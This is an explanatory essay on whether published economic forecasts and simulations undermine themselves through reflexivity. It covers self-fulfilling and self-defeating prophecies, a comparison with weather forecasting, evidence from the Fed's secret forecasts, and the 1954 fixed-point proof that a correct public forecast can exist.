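# Whether a simulated economy is useful when its results are public and people can act on them

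## What is a simulated economy, and why does it matter who reads it?

A simulated economy is a set of equations or a computer program that economists use to work out how a real economy may develop. Central banks, finance ministries and research institutes run such models and publish many of the results. Suppose a central bank's model shows a recession next year, and the bank publishes the result in its quarterly report. The managers of a machine-tool company read it, expect fewer orders and postpone a new factory. Other firms do the same. The builders and suppliers who would have worked on those factories earn less and spend less, and output falls further than it would have if the bank had not published the result.

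When a published forecast or model changes what it describes, the feedback is called reflexivity, or performativity in machine learning. Economists have argued for almost a century about how much it harms their models. The harm depends a good deal on what people want from a model and how much of the model they can see.

### What goes in and what comes out

To run a model, economists start with the latest data on output, employment, prices and debts. They add assumptions about whatever the model does not calculate, such as the oil price or next year's tax rates. They then use the model's equations to project the economy forward one step at a time, often a quarter of a year per step. The result is a path for each variable, such as growth of 0.4% in the first quarter and 0.1% in the second, usually with a band showing how far off the figures could be. Models differ mainly in where their equations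 come from.

A statistical model consists of regularities in past data. In a very simple one, growth this quarter depends on growth and the interest rate in the quarter before:

growth now = a + b × (last growth) + c × (last interest rate) + error

The economist chooses a, b and c so that the equation fits data from the past few decades as closely as possible. Larger versions have one equation for every variable, and each equation contains the past values of all the other variables. These models don't represent people. If firms have tended to cut investment after gloomy forecasts, the estimated numbers reflect that habit along with everything else that happened in those decades, so its effect is hard to separate out.

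Central banks also use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which markets balance and households consider the whole future when deciding how much to work, spend and save. Firms set prices to maximise profit, and a central bank sets the interest rate by a rule. The economist calculates how everyone adjusts to random shocks, such as a jump in energy costs. Most of these models assume rational expectations, meaning that the people in the model forecast as well as the model itself does, so in a sense they act as if they had already read its forecast. Beinhocker (2013), in *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science*, grants that this assumption lets beliefs and events affect each other, but objects that it leaves out any basic limit on what people can know, along with the mistakes and disagreements that result.

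In an agent-based model, a program keeps a separate record for each of many households, firms and banks (the agents) and gives each one rules of behaviour. A firm might raise its price when its stock runs low, and a bank might refuse a loan when the applicant's debts exceed a set multiple of income. At every step the program applies the rules, lets the agents trade and adds up the results. The program does not force supply to match demand, so unsold goods and unemployed workers can pile up, and a recession can arise from the agents' dealings with one another without an outside shock. Many of the rules involve chance, so economists run the program many times and report the spread of results. The agents need not forecast well, and they cannot respond to the program's output unless the programmer writes a rule that gives them access to it.

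### Forecasts, comparisons and warnings

The most familiar use of such a model is forecasting. The only test of a forecast of 1% growth is whether growth turns out close to 1%.

A finance ministry weighing a tax rise wants to know what difference the tax would make, so it runs the model once with the higher tax and once without, and compares the results. The model can be wrong about next year's unemployment and still be useful, because an error that affects both runs equally cancels out when the ministry subtracts one from the other. But the ministry does have to trust the model on how people respond to the tax.

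A warning is different again, since the people who issue it hope it will turn out false. *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*, in the Mises Institute's online edition, notes that people often consult soothsayers because they want to avoid what is coming. ZEW's *Predicting the Future*, a short commentary from a German economic research institute, says that a recession forecast may confirm or disprove itself depending on what policymakers do next. Whether that is a fault depends on the forecast's purpose. If a central bank warns that house prices are heading for a crash, and lenders then tighten their standards and no crash comes, the bank has done its job even though its forecast was wrong.

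### Public and private forecasts

Two economists, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, drew the distinction that most later work depends on. A private forecast is one that the people it concerns cannot read, and a public forecast is one that they can. In the notation of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the subject for computer scientists, a response function R connects the two. If someone publishes the forecast f, the outcome is

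y = R(f)

and the published forecast is correct only if R(f) equals f.

Suppose the economy would have grown by 1% next year, but the central bank's model is faulty and the bank publishes a forecast of −1%. Frightened firms cut investment, and output falls by 1%. So R(−1) = −1, and the forecast is self-fulfilling because publishing it made it come true. Now suppose instead that the model is sound and output would have fallen by 1%. The bank publishes −1%, the government reads the forecast and cuts taxes, and output grows by 0.5%. This forecast is self-defeating, since it would have been exactly right if the bank had kept it private.

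The forecast in the opening example of the machine-tool company is harder to classify. A recession was coming anyway, and the forecast deepened it, say from −1% to −1.6%. Strictly, the forecast was self-defeating, because its figure was right until the bank published it and wrong afterwards, though many people would call it self-fulfilling.

R summarises many reactions, including the government's, and depends on how many people read the forecast and how far they believe it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains its direction by distinguishing "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from "trackers", who do the same. Drivers act as hermits when a traffic service announces that a road is clear and they switch to it and fill it up. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. A forecast tends to defeat itself when shown to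 hermits and can fulfil itself when shown to trackers.

When other firms expand, a firm can have more reason to expand or less. A company that sells to the general public has more reason, because the other firms' workers are its customers. But a company deciding whether to build a shipyard has less reason to do so if it hears that five competitors are building one. Economic forecasts therefore won't all fail in the same way, and some may not fail at all.

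### Morgenstern, Merton, Popper and Soros

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with the mathematician John von Neumann, expected economic forecasts to fail if people believed them. He spent time at Harvard in the 1920s, when the Harvard Economic Service was selling business forecasts that it read off a set of curves, and in 1928 he published a book in Austria arguing against business forecasting. Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), a history of the early American forecasters, quotes Morgenstern's central claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

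According to *It Is "In Principle" Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), a blog post on the book, Morgenstern based his case on economic data and processes as well as on the people involved. He argued that the samples were too small, and their cases too different, to support statistical conclusions. Only the argument about people depends on publication, since the problem with the samples would affect an unpublished forecast too.

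Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes, who is fleeing from Professor Moriarty on the train to Dover. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover, he will go there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. But Moriarty can work that out and get off early too, in which case Holmes should stay on to Dover, and the reasoning never ends. A forecaster seems to be in the same position. If the forecaster corrects the forecast for the public's reaction, the public can react to the correction.

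The example is biased, however, because Holmes and Moriarty want opposite things, and each gains by making the other's prediction wrong. A firm that reads a growth forecast wants to know how much it will sell, and would be content if the forecast came true. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved in 1954 that under fairly mild conditions there is at least one forecast that will still be correct after it is published and everyone has reacted to it.

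The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. In his imaginary example, depositors at a sound, well-run bank in 1932 come to believe a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to take their money out, and the bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once. Merton thought this was peculiar to human affairs, and noted that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not alter its orbit. He discussed forecasts that destroy themselves, which he called suicidal prophecies, in a footnote.

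Merton also pointed out that after the bank fails, whoever spread the rumour can cite the failure as proof of having been right. Similarly, the faulty model in the example above has a perfect score because it predicted a recession that would not have happened without its forecast. A good record of public forecasts may therefore mean that the model is good, or only that people acted on what it predicted.

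Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tests this by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. Researchers can answer that for painkillers by giving some patients an inert substance and telling them it is morphine. Nobody can rerun a national recession with a different forecast, so the evidence for whole economies has to be less direct.

The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the event predicted the "Oedipus effect", after the king in Greek myth whose parents abandoned him because of an oracle and so set in motion the events it had foretold. This definition, from his autobiography *Unended Quest*, covers both of the cases that Morgenstern and Merton had treated separately. Popper at first believed that the effect distinguished the social sciences from the natural ones. He later gave up the idea, arguing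 that expectations help to bring about what is expected in biology too, though he did not name the biological cases there. Economists still face the problem either way, because people read growth forecasts and can act on them.

The investor George Soros, who studied under Popper, made reflexivity the centre of a theory of financial markets in his 1987 book, *The Alchemy of Finance*. In this theory, no one has to issue a forecast. *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle* (Soros, 2014) describes people as trying to understand the world and, at the same time, to change it to their advantage. Their views are always partly mistaken, the mistakes affect what they do, their actions change events, and the events change their views. Morgenstern's puzzle involves only two men reasoning about each other, and he at first called it an insoluble paradox. His 1944 book on game theory,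 written with von Neumann, solved it by having each man choose his station at random, with calculated odds. In Soros's theory the loop unfolds over time and produces uncertainty instead of paradox, because each round of trading happens before anyone has finished thinking.

Soros describes reflexivity so loosely that it is hard to tell what would not count as reflexive. Beinhocker tightens the account with the example of a thermostat, which senses a room's temperature and also changes it. That is feedback, but the thermostat always follows the same rule, whereas people in an economy revise their rules while others are revising theirs. R itself can therefore shift when a forecast is published. Firms that cut investment after three recession warnings, and saw no recession, may ignore the fourth.

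### What readers react to

In the opening example, the managers saw one number and did not need to know how the bank arrived at it. A rumour with the same content and authority would have had the same effect. When people react to a result alone, the forecaster can at least try to estimate their reaction and allow for it in the number.

Sometimes people react to the model's equations, or to the theory behind them. Soros's example is the belief that markets are efficient, meaning roughly that prices already reflect what is known. Investors who accept it invest differently, which changes the market, though not necessarily by making it more efficient. Biggs lists self-fulfilling theories of society as a separate type and gives Marxism as a possible case, since people who are convinced that capitalism must end in revolution may try to start one. A bank can also deliberately exploit the model its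 regulator uses to judge its risk. If the bank has a copy, its staff can test different portfolios until they find one that scores well. Adjusting a published number would not prevent this, because the bank is changing the inputs.

People also react to the policy that a government bases on the model. Suppose a finance ministry's model shows that a temporary cut in sales tax will raise spending, and the ministry makes the cut. Shoppers buy their refrigerators this year instead of next. If the ministry repeats the cut every other year, shoppers learn to wait for it, and the relation between tax and spending that economists estimated from the first cut no longer holds. Shoppers would behave the same way even if the ministry kept its forecasts and equations secret, because they are responding to the price of a refrigerator.

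## How does forecasting an economy differ from forecasting the weather?

Millions of people act on public weather forecasts. Farmers bring in hay early and airlines reroute flights, yet the forecasts have kept improving for more than forty years. This gives some hope that published economic simulations can be useful too, provided that an economy is enough like the weather.

### Doyne Farmer's proposal

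J. Doyne Farmer, an Oxford physicist who once ran a company that used computers to predict share prices, thinks economists should copy meteorologists. *Collective Awareness* (Farmer and Ross, 2018) pairs his essay with a reply by the economist Don Ross. Farmer writes that weather forecasts have improved by about a day per decade since 1980, so a two-day forecast becomes as accurate as a one-day forecast was ten years earlier. He puts the cost of weather forecasting at $5 billion a year and the benefit at $30 billion.

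Slides from ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, show the same pace: its seven-day forecast in 2020 was as good as its five-day forecast in 2000. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) reports one measure of skill, which goes back to 1981. It compares the predicted pressure pattern about five kilometres up with the pattern that later occurs, both taken as differences from the seasonal normal. The score is the number of days ahead at which the correlation between the two drops below 80%. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, skill rose more in 2025 than in any year for over a decade. Progress is slower at longer range. The centre still finds the third and fourth weeks ahead very hard to forecast, and its seasonal forecasts had only modest skill that year.

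A conventional weather forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current temperatures, winds, pressures and humidities at points on a grid. In ECMWF's physics-based model, the points are about nine kilometres apart. The program uses the equations of fluid flow to calculate the values a few minutes later, and repeats this until it reaches the time being forecast. Farmer points out on the podcast Mindscape that the equations fit on one line but have no general solution, so nobody can skip the step-by-step calculation.

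Farmer wants economists to model the economy the way forecasters model the weather, with households and firms in place of grid points. On Big Brains (2024), a University of Chicago podcast, he says standard economic models are like an attempt to model the weather from the average temperature, pressure and wind speed of the whole globe. In the interview in Ara's *J. Doyne Farmer, physicist* (2026), he describes his present aim as a simulation with millions of people and businesses, in which governments could try out a new tax or minimum wage.

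Farmer knows that people would read this simulation's results. In the essay in Farmer and Ross, he says that economics is much harder than physics because people can think, and may respond to a prediction in a way that makes it wrong. But he doesn't consider this problem fatal, and he is right that it is only one of several differences between economic and weather forecasts.

### Readers, laws, measurements and trials

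Publishing a forecast of rain does not make rain more or less likely, so the response function R(f) is the same for every f. This helps meteorologists learn from their mistakes. If they forecast a high of 18 degrees and the temperature reaches 20, they know that the model ran two degrees too cold, and they can look for the cause. A central bank that forecasts 1% growth and then sees 2% cannot be sure that its model was too pessimistic, because the forecast itself may have led people to act in ways that raised growth.

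The laws of the atmosphere are also known and stable. Air obeys the same equations of motion now as it did in 1950, when meteorologists ran the first numerical forecasts. Economists have no comparable equations for human behaviour. Farmer and Foley admit in *The economy needs agent-based modelling* (2009) that modellers often choose their agents' rules by common sense and guesswork. Even a good rule can go out of date. In *Are business cycles chaotic?* (2017), Doyne Farmer grants that the economy evolves as institutions and technologies change. For example, mortgage-backed securities let banks sell their home loans to investors. An estimate of how banks lend, based on data from before the boom in these securities, would have been a poor guide to 2008 even if nobody had published a forecast.

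Knowing the laws that govern a system may matter less for forecasting than whether those laws stay the same. In 2025 ECMWF began issuing forecasts from an AI system that learns weather patterns from a record going back to 1979 instead of solving the equations of fluid flow. According to ECMWF, its errors are 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. The AI system still depends on physics, because the centre uses its physics-based model to turn scattered observations into the complete picture of the atmosphere from which the AI system starts. Even so, the result suggests that forecasters can do well without writing down the laws if the laws don't change and the record is long enough. Economists have a shorter record, and the economy kept changing over the period it covers.

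Forecasters have far more data on the weather than on the economy. According to ECMWF's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the centre receives 800 million observations a day and uses 60 million of them in its physics-based model. Statisticians publish many of the main figures for the economy as a whole once a quarter and may revise them a year or two later. Doyne Farmer (2025), in *Quantitative agent-based models*, counts about 300 quarterly data points since the Second World War. Output, employment and inflation also tend to move together, and each quarter resembles the one before, so the points contain less information than their number suggests. One of Farmer's students compressed the standard series into about 500 bytes, roughly the size of a short paragraph of text. Economists must use this data to estimate the 40 or 50 adjustable numbers in a typical central bank model.

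*How complexity can resolve the crisis in economics* (ONS Data Science Campus, 2019), a set of slides on the UK statistics office's site, describes a Catch-22 for economists: the economy evolves, so data from the distant past are of little use, but the short record that remains is only enough to estimate simple models, and the economy is not simple.

Weather forecasters also get far more practice. A meteorologist who issues a forecast every morning learns 365 times a year how accurate it was. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report*, count 347 official forecasts for Atlantic storms in the 2024 season, with the smallest errors on record for the storms' paths at every range. The National Hurricane Center publishes individual forecast errors going back to 1970 on its *Forecast Verification* page.

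Weather forecasts can be checked for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A meteorologist can collect all the days on which the forecast gave a 30% chance of rain and count how many were wet. The United States had only twelve recessions between the end of the Second World War and 2020, so checking a 30% chance of recession in the same way would take much longer than one economist's career.

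More practice would also help forecasters learn how readers respond. On Big Brains, Farmer says he would like to do for economic decisions what Google Maps did for traffic planning. Traffic is in one respect a better comparison than weather, because drivers change their route after looking at the map. But a navigation service can measure within minutes how strongly drivers respond and allow for it the next morning, so in effect it estimates R by trial and error. A central bank that publishes four forecasts a year could try the same, but by the time it had enough trials, firms might respond differently.

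### Storms, droughts and climate

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. ECO Magazine's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season to End with Seasonal Activity Predicted Ranges* (2025) reports that four days earlier, the National Hurricane Center had projected a path that was off by only about 13 miles. The center also gave almost three days' notice that the storm would arrive as a Category 5, the strongest category. The storm would have taken the same path if the center had told no one. But people also use weather forecasts to predict things that do depend on how readers respond, so the distinction between forecasting the weather and forecasting an economy is not completely clean.

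Publishing a forecast of a storm's path can't change where the storm goes, but publishing a forecast of its deaths can change how many people die. This storm killed 45 people in Jamaica and 43 in Haiti, according to preliminary figures from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. If the center had also published a forecast of deaths, people who read it would have had more reason to move to higher ground, and the more of them moved, the less accurate the forecast would have been.

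A drought forecast may change the water levels it predicts. A water shortage is the gap between what people want to use and what the reservoirs hold, and both depend on what people expect. *Forecasting in the presence of expectations* (2016) uses drought to show that a forecast can go wrong by covering only part of such a system. The forecast changes how supply and demand affect each other, which makes its prediction of future water levels inaccurate.

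Farmers in a region might hear in March that the reservoir will be 20% short by August. If they plant crops that need less water, the shortage may be only 5%. But if each farmer fills a private pond while there is still water to take, the reservoir may run low by June. The rainfall is the same in both cases, so a hydrologist who predicts it correctly but ignores how farmers will respond could overestimate or underestimate the shortage.

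The strength of this effect depends on whether people use the forecasts, and often they don't. *Feeling at risk matters*, an older survey of people who run community water systems in South Carolina and part of Pennsylvania, starts from the observation that most water managers make minimal use of weather and climate forecasts. The survey found that managers who thought the forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than managers who did not. Use depended most on whether managers expected trouble from the weather in the next ten years. A forecaster in such a region could ignore how readers respond to the forecast without losing much accuracy, at least until a bad drought made them take notice.

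Climate projections resemble weather forecasts in some ways and economic forecasts in others. The physics does not depend on what anyone believes, but the amount of carbon dioxide in the air depends on what people burn, and a frightening projection may persuade them to burn less. Climate scientists can treat the two separately. For example, they can calculate how much another 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide would warm the world without predicting whether people will emit it. Farmer's essay in Farmer and Ross describes a climate model as a weather simulation run for a long time under changed conditions, so it benefits from every improvement in weather forecasting. Economists have no equivalent of the weather model to build on. People also respond more slowly to climate projections than to economic forecasts. Governments take decades to change an energy system, whereas a firm can cancel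 an order the week a gloomy forecast comes out.

These cases suggest sorting forecasts by whether readers can change the outcome before it arrives, rather than by whether the subject is physical or social. Some economic quantities would then be grouped with storms. The number of people who will turn 65 in five years' time matters greatly to a country's finance ministry, but it hardly depends on what the ministry publishes about it. Investment next quarter is much more sensitive to published forecasts.

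### Is reflexivity the main reason that economic forecasts miss?

According to the textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*, by the statisticians Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, something is easier to forecast when forecasters understand its causes and have plenty of data about it, when the future resembles the past, and when the forecast does not affect the outcome. Electricity demand comes close to meeting all of these conditions. It depends mainly on temperature and the calendar, power companies have long records, and few households read the forecast before they use electricity. Economic growth falls short on every condition, so when a growth forecast is wrong, forecasters cannot tell from the error alone which condition was responsible.

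Some economic forecasts fail for clear reasons that have little or nothing to do with people reading them. In Farmer and Ross, Farmer says that in 2006 economists at the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's main statistical model, to estimate what would happen if house prices fell by 20%. The model predicted only mild discomfort for the economy, which Farmer says was wrong by a factor of twenty. It contained no banking system, so it could not show banks failing. Forecasters in the autumn of 2019 missed the slump of 2020 because they did not know that a pandemic was coming.

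Weather forecasts can also be wrong for purely atmospheric reasons, and they can fail on one quantity while succeeding on another. According to the summary in CIRA's *New Publication*, a notice from a Colorado research institute, the very rapid intensification of some Atlantic storms in 2025 made the National Hurricane Center's forecasts of storm strength less accurate, but its forecasts of storm paths were better than the average of the previous five years.

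The Federal Reserve has unintentionally run a rough experiment on whether publishing a forecast makes it less accurate. Before each meeting to set interest rates, its staff prepare a detailed forecast of growth, unemployment and inflation. The Fed keeps this forecast, long known as the Greenbook and now as the Tealbook, secret for about five years, so households and firms cannot react to it. Private forecasters and the Congressional Budget Office publish their forecasts of the same quantities straight away. If publication were the main cause of forecast errors, one might expect the secret forecasts to be far more accurate.

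Secrecy is an unlikely explanation for the early success of the Fed staff's inflation forecasts. In a 2000 paper, Christina and David Romer compared the staff's forecasts up to 1991 with those of commercial forecasters. The staff did so much better that someone who had both would have done best to ignore the commercial ones. The Fed employs a large staff who study the economy full time, which could account for the advantage without secrecy. Antonello D'Agostino and Karl Whelan later extended the comparison past 1991 and found that most of the advantage had disappeared, though the forecasts were as secret as before.

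David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip, who worked out the error margins that the Fed publishes with its policymakers' projections, compared the errors of the Fed's staff, the Congressional Budget Office and several private forecasters over twenty-year periods. All were similarly accurate. For growth a year or two ahead, a typical error was roughly two percentage points, in an economy that usually grows by 2 or 3%. The Fed staff's forecasts were kept secret and were still about as inaccurate as the others, so secrecy evidently does not make a forecast good.

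This is weaker evidence against reflexivity than it looks. The staff and the private forecasters are predicting the same economy, and people in that economy have already read the private forecasts. If gloomy published forecasts reduce growth from 1% to zero, zero is the right forecast for everyone, including the staff, who did not publish theirs. A proper test would need to compare the US economy with how it would have performed if nobody had published a forecast.

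The Fed also acts on its staff's work. Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 4%, policymakers raise interest rates in response, and inflation comes out at 2.5%. The forecast was wrong because policymakers acted on it, even though the public never saw it. The staff can partly guard against this by stating what interest rate they assume, but then the forecast applies only if policymakers choose that rate. And when policymakers raise rates, people outside the Fed can guess that it expects higher inflation, which partly reveals the forecast.

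This also makes the usual statistical tests of forecasters unreliable. Economists often check whether a forecaster's errors follow a pattern, because someone trying to minimise errors should notice a pattern and correct for it. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) cites many studies, including the Romers', that treat such patterns as a sign that forecasters are irrational or mind errors in one direction more than in the other. It argues that neither conclusion follows when there is feedback. In the example above, staff who accurately warned every time inflation threatened to rise would seem to have overestimated inflation year after year.

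The Fed's record therefore cannot show how large the total effect of published forecasts is, but it does show that a forecaster gains little accuracy merely by hiding the result. Together with the forecasting failures of 2008 and 2020, this makes it likely that most of a typical error in forecasting growth comes from ordinary ignorance and would remain even if nobody read the forecast.

### Roger Farmer's reply

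The sharpest disagreement about the weather comparison, between Doyne Farmer and the economist Roger Farmer, concerns this ignorance. It began with business cycles, the irregular alternation of booms and recessions. Most central bank models explain these cycles with an idea from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who compared the economy to a rocking horse that someone keeps hitting with a stick. The horse would come to rest if left alone. The blows represent random shocks, such as a sudden change in productivity, and the models describe only how the economy responds to each one.

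In *Are business cycles chaotic?* Doyne Farmer objects that the random shocks used to explain recessions are just a name for what economists do not understand. English weather turns from sun to rain and back without an outside shock, because the equations that govern the air produce irregular motion by themselves, which mathematicians call chaos. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical starting points lead to very different futures, so weather forecasts fail beyond a few weeks. But the motion still follows rules, so short-range forecasts can work. Farmer argues that if recessions arise in this way, economists have some chance of predicting them, whereas a model that attributes them to random shocks makes them unpredictable by assumption.

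Roger Farmer (2016), in *Not Keen on more Chaos in the Future of Macroeconomics*, a blog post against the economist Steve Keen, recalls a 1985 conference in Paris where many leading theorists discussed whether chaos theory could explain the economy. One speaker, William Brock, described an experiment with coloured fluid between two cylinders. As physicists turned the inner cylinder faster, the fluid went from calm to regular cycles and then to chaos, and at a certain speed three equations described its motion well. The physicists could establish this because they could collect as much data as they liked. Economists have a few hundred data points, too few to distinguish simple chaos from a plain model with random shocks, so Farmer concludes that they should use the plain model until they have better data.

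Doyne Farmer replies that the economists tested only for chaos that a few numbers can describe, and that the same tests would find no chaos in the weather, which is certainly chaotic. This is a fair objection to their evidence against chaos in the economy, but it is not evidence that the economy is chaotic.

In his reply, *Making Sense of Chaos with the Windy-Boat*, Roger Farmer agrees that economies are chaotic. He also dislikes the rocking horse model, because US unemployment has wandered between 3% and 25% without returning to any one level. But he questions why the chaos matters, and he rejects the plan to simulate millions of agents. He would instead model the economy as a sailboat with a broken rudder. A gust blows the boat somewhere new and it stays there until the next gust, just as a recession can leave unemployment high for years. A model of this kind is small enough for economists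 to estimate from the data they have.

Neither man mentions the readers of forecasts in these posts. They would disagree just as much if every forecast were secret, because they disagree about how much detail a short record can support. Doyne Farmer has since proposed, in *Quantitative agent-based models*, setting the rules of a simulation from data on individual households and firms, of which there are vastly more than 300. Don Ross doubts that this will help with the next crisis. In his reply in Farmer and Ross, he expects that crisis to come from global financial markets, which strongly affect what companies do with their resources but are little affected by those decisions.

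Records of a million households in a calm year show in detail how those households differ, but they contain very little about how the same people behave when their neighbours are losing their jobs. Economists still have to wait for a recession to observe that.

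## Can a published forecast still come true?

Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern's argument that a forecaster who allows for the public's reaction will have to keep correcting the forecast forever. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani considered the price of a commodity whose producers read price forecasts, and Simon considered election polls in the other paper.

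Suppose 52% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a poll, but some of them stay at home when victory looks safe. The candidate loses half a point for each point the published forecast is above 50%. If the pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 51%. If the pollster then corrects the forecast to 51%, more supporters turn out and the candidate gets 51.5%. Both forecasts are wrong, but a forecast of 51⅓% would be right, because publishing it lowers the candidate's share by two thirds of a point, from 52% to 51⅓%.

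Mathematicians call such a forecast, with R(f) = f, a fixed point of the response function R.

### The proof

The 1954 proof that a fixed point exists assumes that R is bounded, meaning that the outcome stays within some range whatever anyone publishes. For annual growth, the range could be −20% to +20%. The proof also assumes that R is continuous, which means roughly that a very small change in the forecast produces only a very small change in the outcome.

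The gap between outcome and forecast is R(f) − f. If the forecast is −20, the gap is zero or positive, because the outcome cannot be any lower. If the forecast is +20, the gap is zero or negative, because the outcome cannot be any higher. If the gap is zero at either end, that forecast is correct. Otherwise, the gap is positive at −20 and negative at +20. Since the gap is continuous in f, it must be zero at some forecast in between, where R(f) = f.

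Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present the same argument as a drawing. They put the forecast along the bottom of a square and the outcome up the side, so that correct forecasts lie on the diagonal. A line showing the outcome of each forecast runs from the left edge to the right edge, and if it is unbroken and stays inside the square, it must touch the diagonal. It may cross the diagonal several times, in which case several forecasts would come true. A central bank that forecasts growth, inflation and unemployment together needs a version of the argument for several variables, which the 1954 papers took from a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

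The proof can fail without a bound. If people always outdo the forecast by one point, so that y = f + 1, no forecast is correct. No real economy could do this for every f, because growth would eventually reach a physical limit. But if people did outdo every forecast up to that limit, the only correct forecast would be the limit, so a correct forecast may be far from what the economy would have done without one.

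The theorem is also conditional. Grunberg and Modigliani claimed that a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is. In their conclusion, which Rochberg (1967) reprints in the RAND paper *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, they wrote that their argument did not address whether private forecasting is possible, and they thought that most of the difficulty lay there. If a central bank's private forecasts miss growth by two percentage points, the existence of a fixed point will not make them more accurate.

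### Two economies with the same correct forecast

People can know that a correct forecast exists without knowing how to find it. An obvious method is to publish a number, wait for the outcome and publish that outcome as the next forecast. Whether this works depends on how people react.

In two imaginary economies, growth (y) depends on the published forecast (f). In the first, firms expand when they read that growth will be high, and y = 1 + 0.5f. In the second, the government acts strongly to slow growth whenever a boom is forecast, and y = 5 − 1.5f. The correct forecast is 2 in both, since 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and 5 − 1.5 × 2 = 2. The table shows what happens if the forecaster starts at 3 and then publishes each outcome as the next forecast.

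| Round | Forecast and outcome if y = 1 + 0.5f | Forecast and outcome if y = 5 − 1.5f |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 → 2.5 | 3 → 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 → 2.25 | 0.5 → 4.25 |
| 3 | 2.25 → 2.125 | 4.25 → −1.375 |
| 4 | 2.125 → 2.0625 | −1.375 → 7.0625 |

With the expanding firms, each outcome is half as far from 2 as the forecast was, so the forecasts soon become accurate. With the nervous government, each outcome is on the other side of 2 and one and a half times as far away as the forecast was, so the forecasts get worse every round. In general, if y = a + bf, each round multiplies the difference from the fixed point by b, so republishing makes the forecasts accurate only if b is between −1 and 1.

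The philosopher Roger Buck thought the 1954 theorem required this kind of convergence. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965) replied in *Reflexive Prediction* that this was an "admittedly tempting mistake". The theorem concerns whether a correct forecast exists, and a forecaster who knows R can calculate that forecast and publish it at once. In the economy with the nervous government, the forecaster would publish 2 in the first round, and growth would be 2.

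A forecaster who doesn't know R can still do better than republishing the last outcome. If R is a straight line and nothing else disturbs growth, the forecaster can work it out from the first two rounds in the right-hand column. Growth rose by 3.75 when the forecast fell by 2.5, so the slope is −1.5 and the line crosses the diagonal at 2. The forecaster can also move each new forecast only halfway towards the last outcome. After forecasting 3 and seeing 0.5, the forecaster publishes 1.75 and growth comes out at 2.375. The next two forecasts are 2.0625 and about 1.98. The growing swings in the table therefore come from the forecaster's method as much as from the economy.

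Rochberg looked at a different endless sequence, the reactions to a single forecast. A president announces that the stock market will fall sharply, and a share x of investors believe it and sell. Of those, a share x also expect the other believers to push prices down, and sell for that reason as well, and so on without end. If investors give every round the same weight, total selling is

x + x² + x³ + ... = x / (1 − x)

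When x is one half, the total is 1, twice the first round. When x is 0.9, the total is 9, ten times the first round. Rochberg admitted that the model is crude, since nobody can sell the same shares twice. But it shows that an infinite chain of reactions can have a finite and even modest total, as long as each round is smaller than the one before.

### What the forecaster has to know

The forecaster must know R to calculate a fixed point in advance, and Palacio-Vera stresses that this includes knowing how much people will believe the forecast. Each degree of belief has a different correct forecast.

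In the economy with the nervous government, everyone believed the forecast completely. Suppose instead that the growth people expect, e, is halfway between the published forecast, f, and the 1% they would have expected without it. If actual growth is y = 5 − 1.5e, then y = 4.25 − 0.75f, and the correct forecast is about 2.43% instead of 2%. If the bank publishes 2% because it thinks everyone believes the forecast, growth will be 2.75%.

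Palacio-Vera also describes a case in which a forecaster doesn't need to know how many people will believe the forecast. In his model, people revise their expectations after every mistake. If enough of them are hermits, who go against the crowd, the group settles on one stable outcome, which the forecaster can announce correctly. This works because, in the example above, if people have already learned from experience to expect growth of 2, a forecast of 2 leaves their expectations unchanged whether they believe it or not. But then they learn nothing new from the forecast. Forecasters would most like to publish when people's expectations are wrong, and then they do need to know how many will believe the forecast.

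A mistake about R leads to a larger forecast error when people react against the forecast than when they follow it. If the forecaster publishes 2.2 instead of 2, growth in the economy with the expanding firms is 2.1, because the firms' response moves growth part of the way toward the published figure. The forecast is off by only 0.1. With the nervous government, the response moves growth away from the published figure, to 1.7, and the forecast is off by 0.5.

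Palacio-Vera reports a related 1964 finding by the economist Rothschild about a farm product whose price swings as growers respond to it. Perfect public forecasts reduced the swings and the price settled, provided the market was stable to begin with. When the forecasts were imperfect, the price never reached equilibrium.

### What if people's reactions jump?

The mathematician Karl Aubert criticized Simon's proof in the early 1980s. He argued that a theorem about continuous variables does not apply to people and votes, which come in whole numbers, and that mathematics alone cannot establish what is possible in society. He also thought the proof was unnecessary, because pollsters had already published election forecasts that came true.

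Simon defended the result, and returned to the subject many years later in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (Simon, 1997). After Aubert's papers, the cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection about continuity in a book, and the economist Steven Durlauf wrote in a review that the objection missed the point. In a 1998 letter to *Times Higher Education*, Barrow insisted that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

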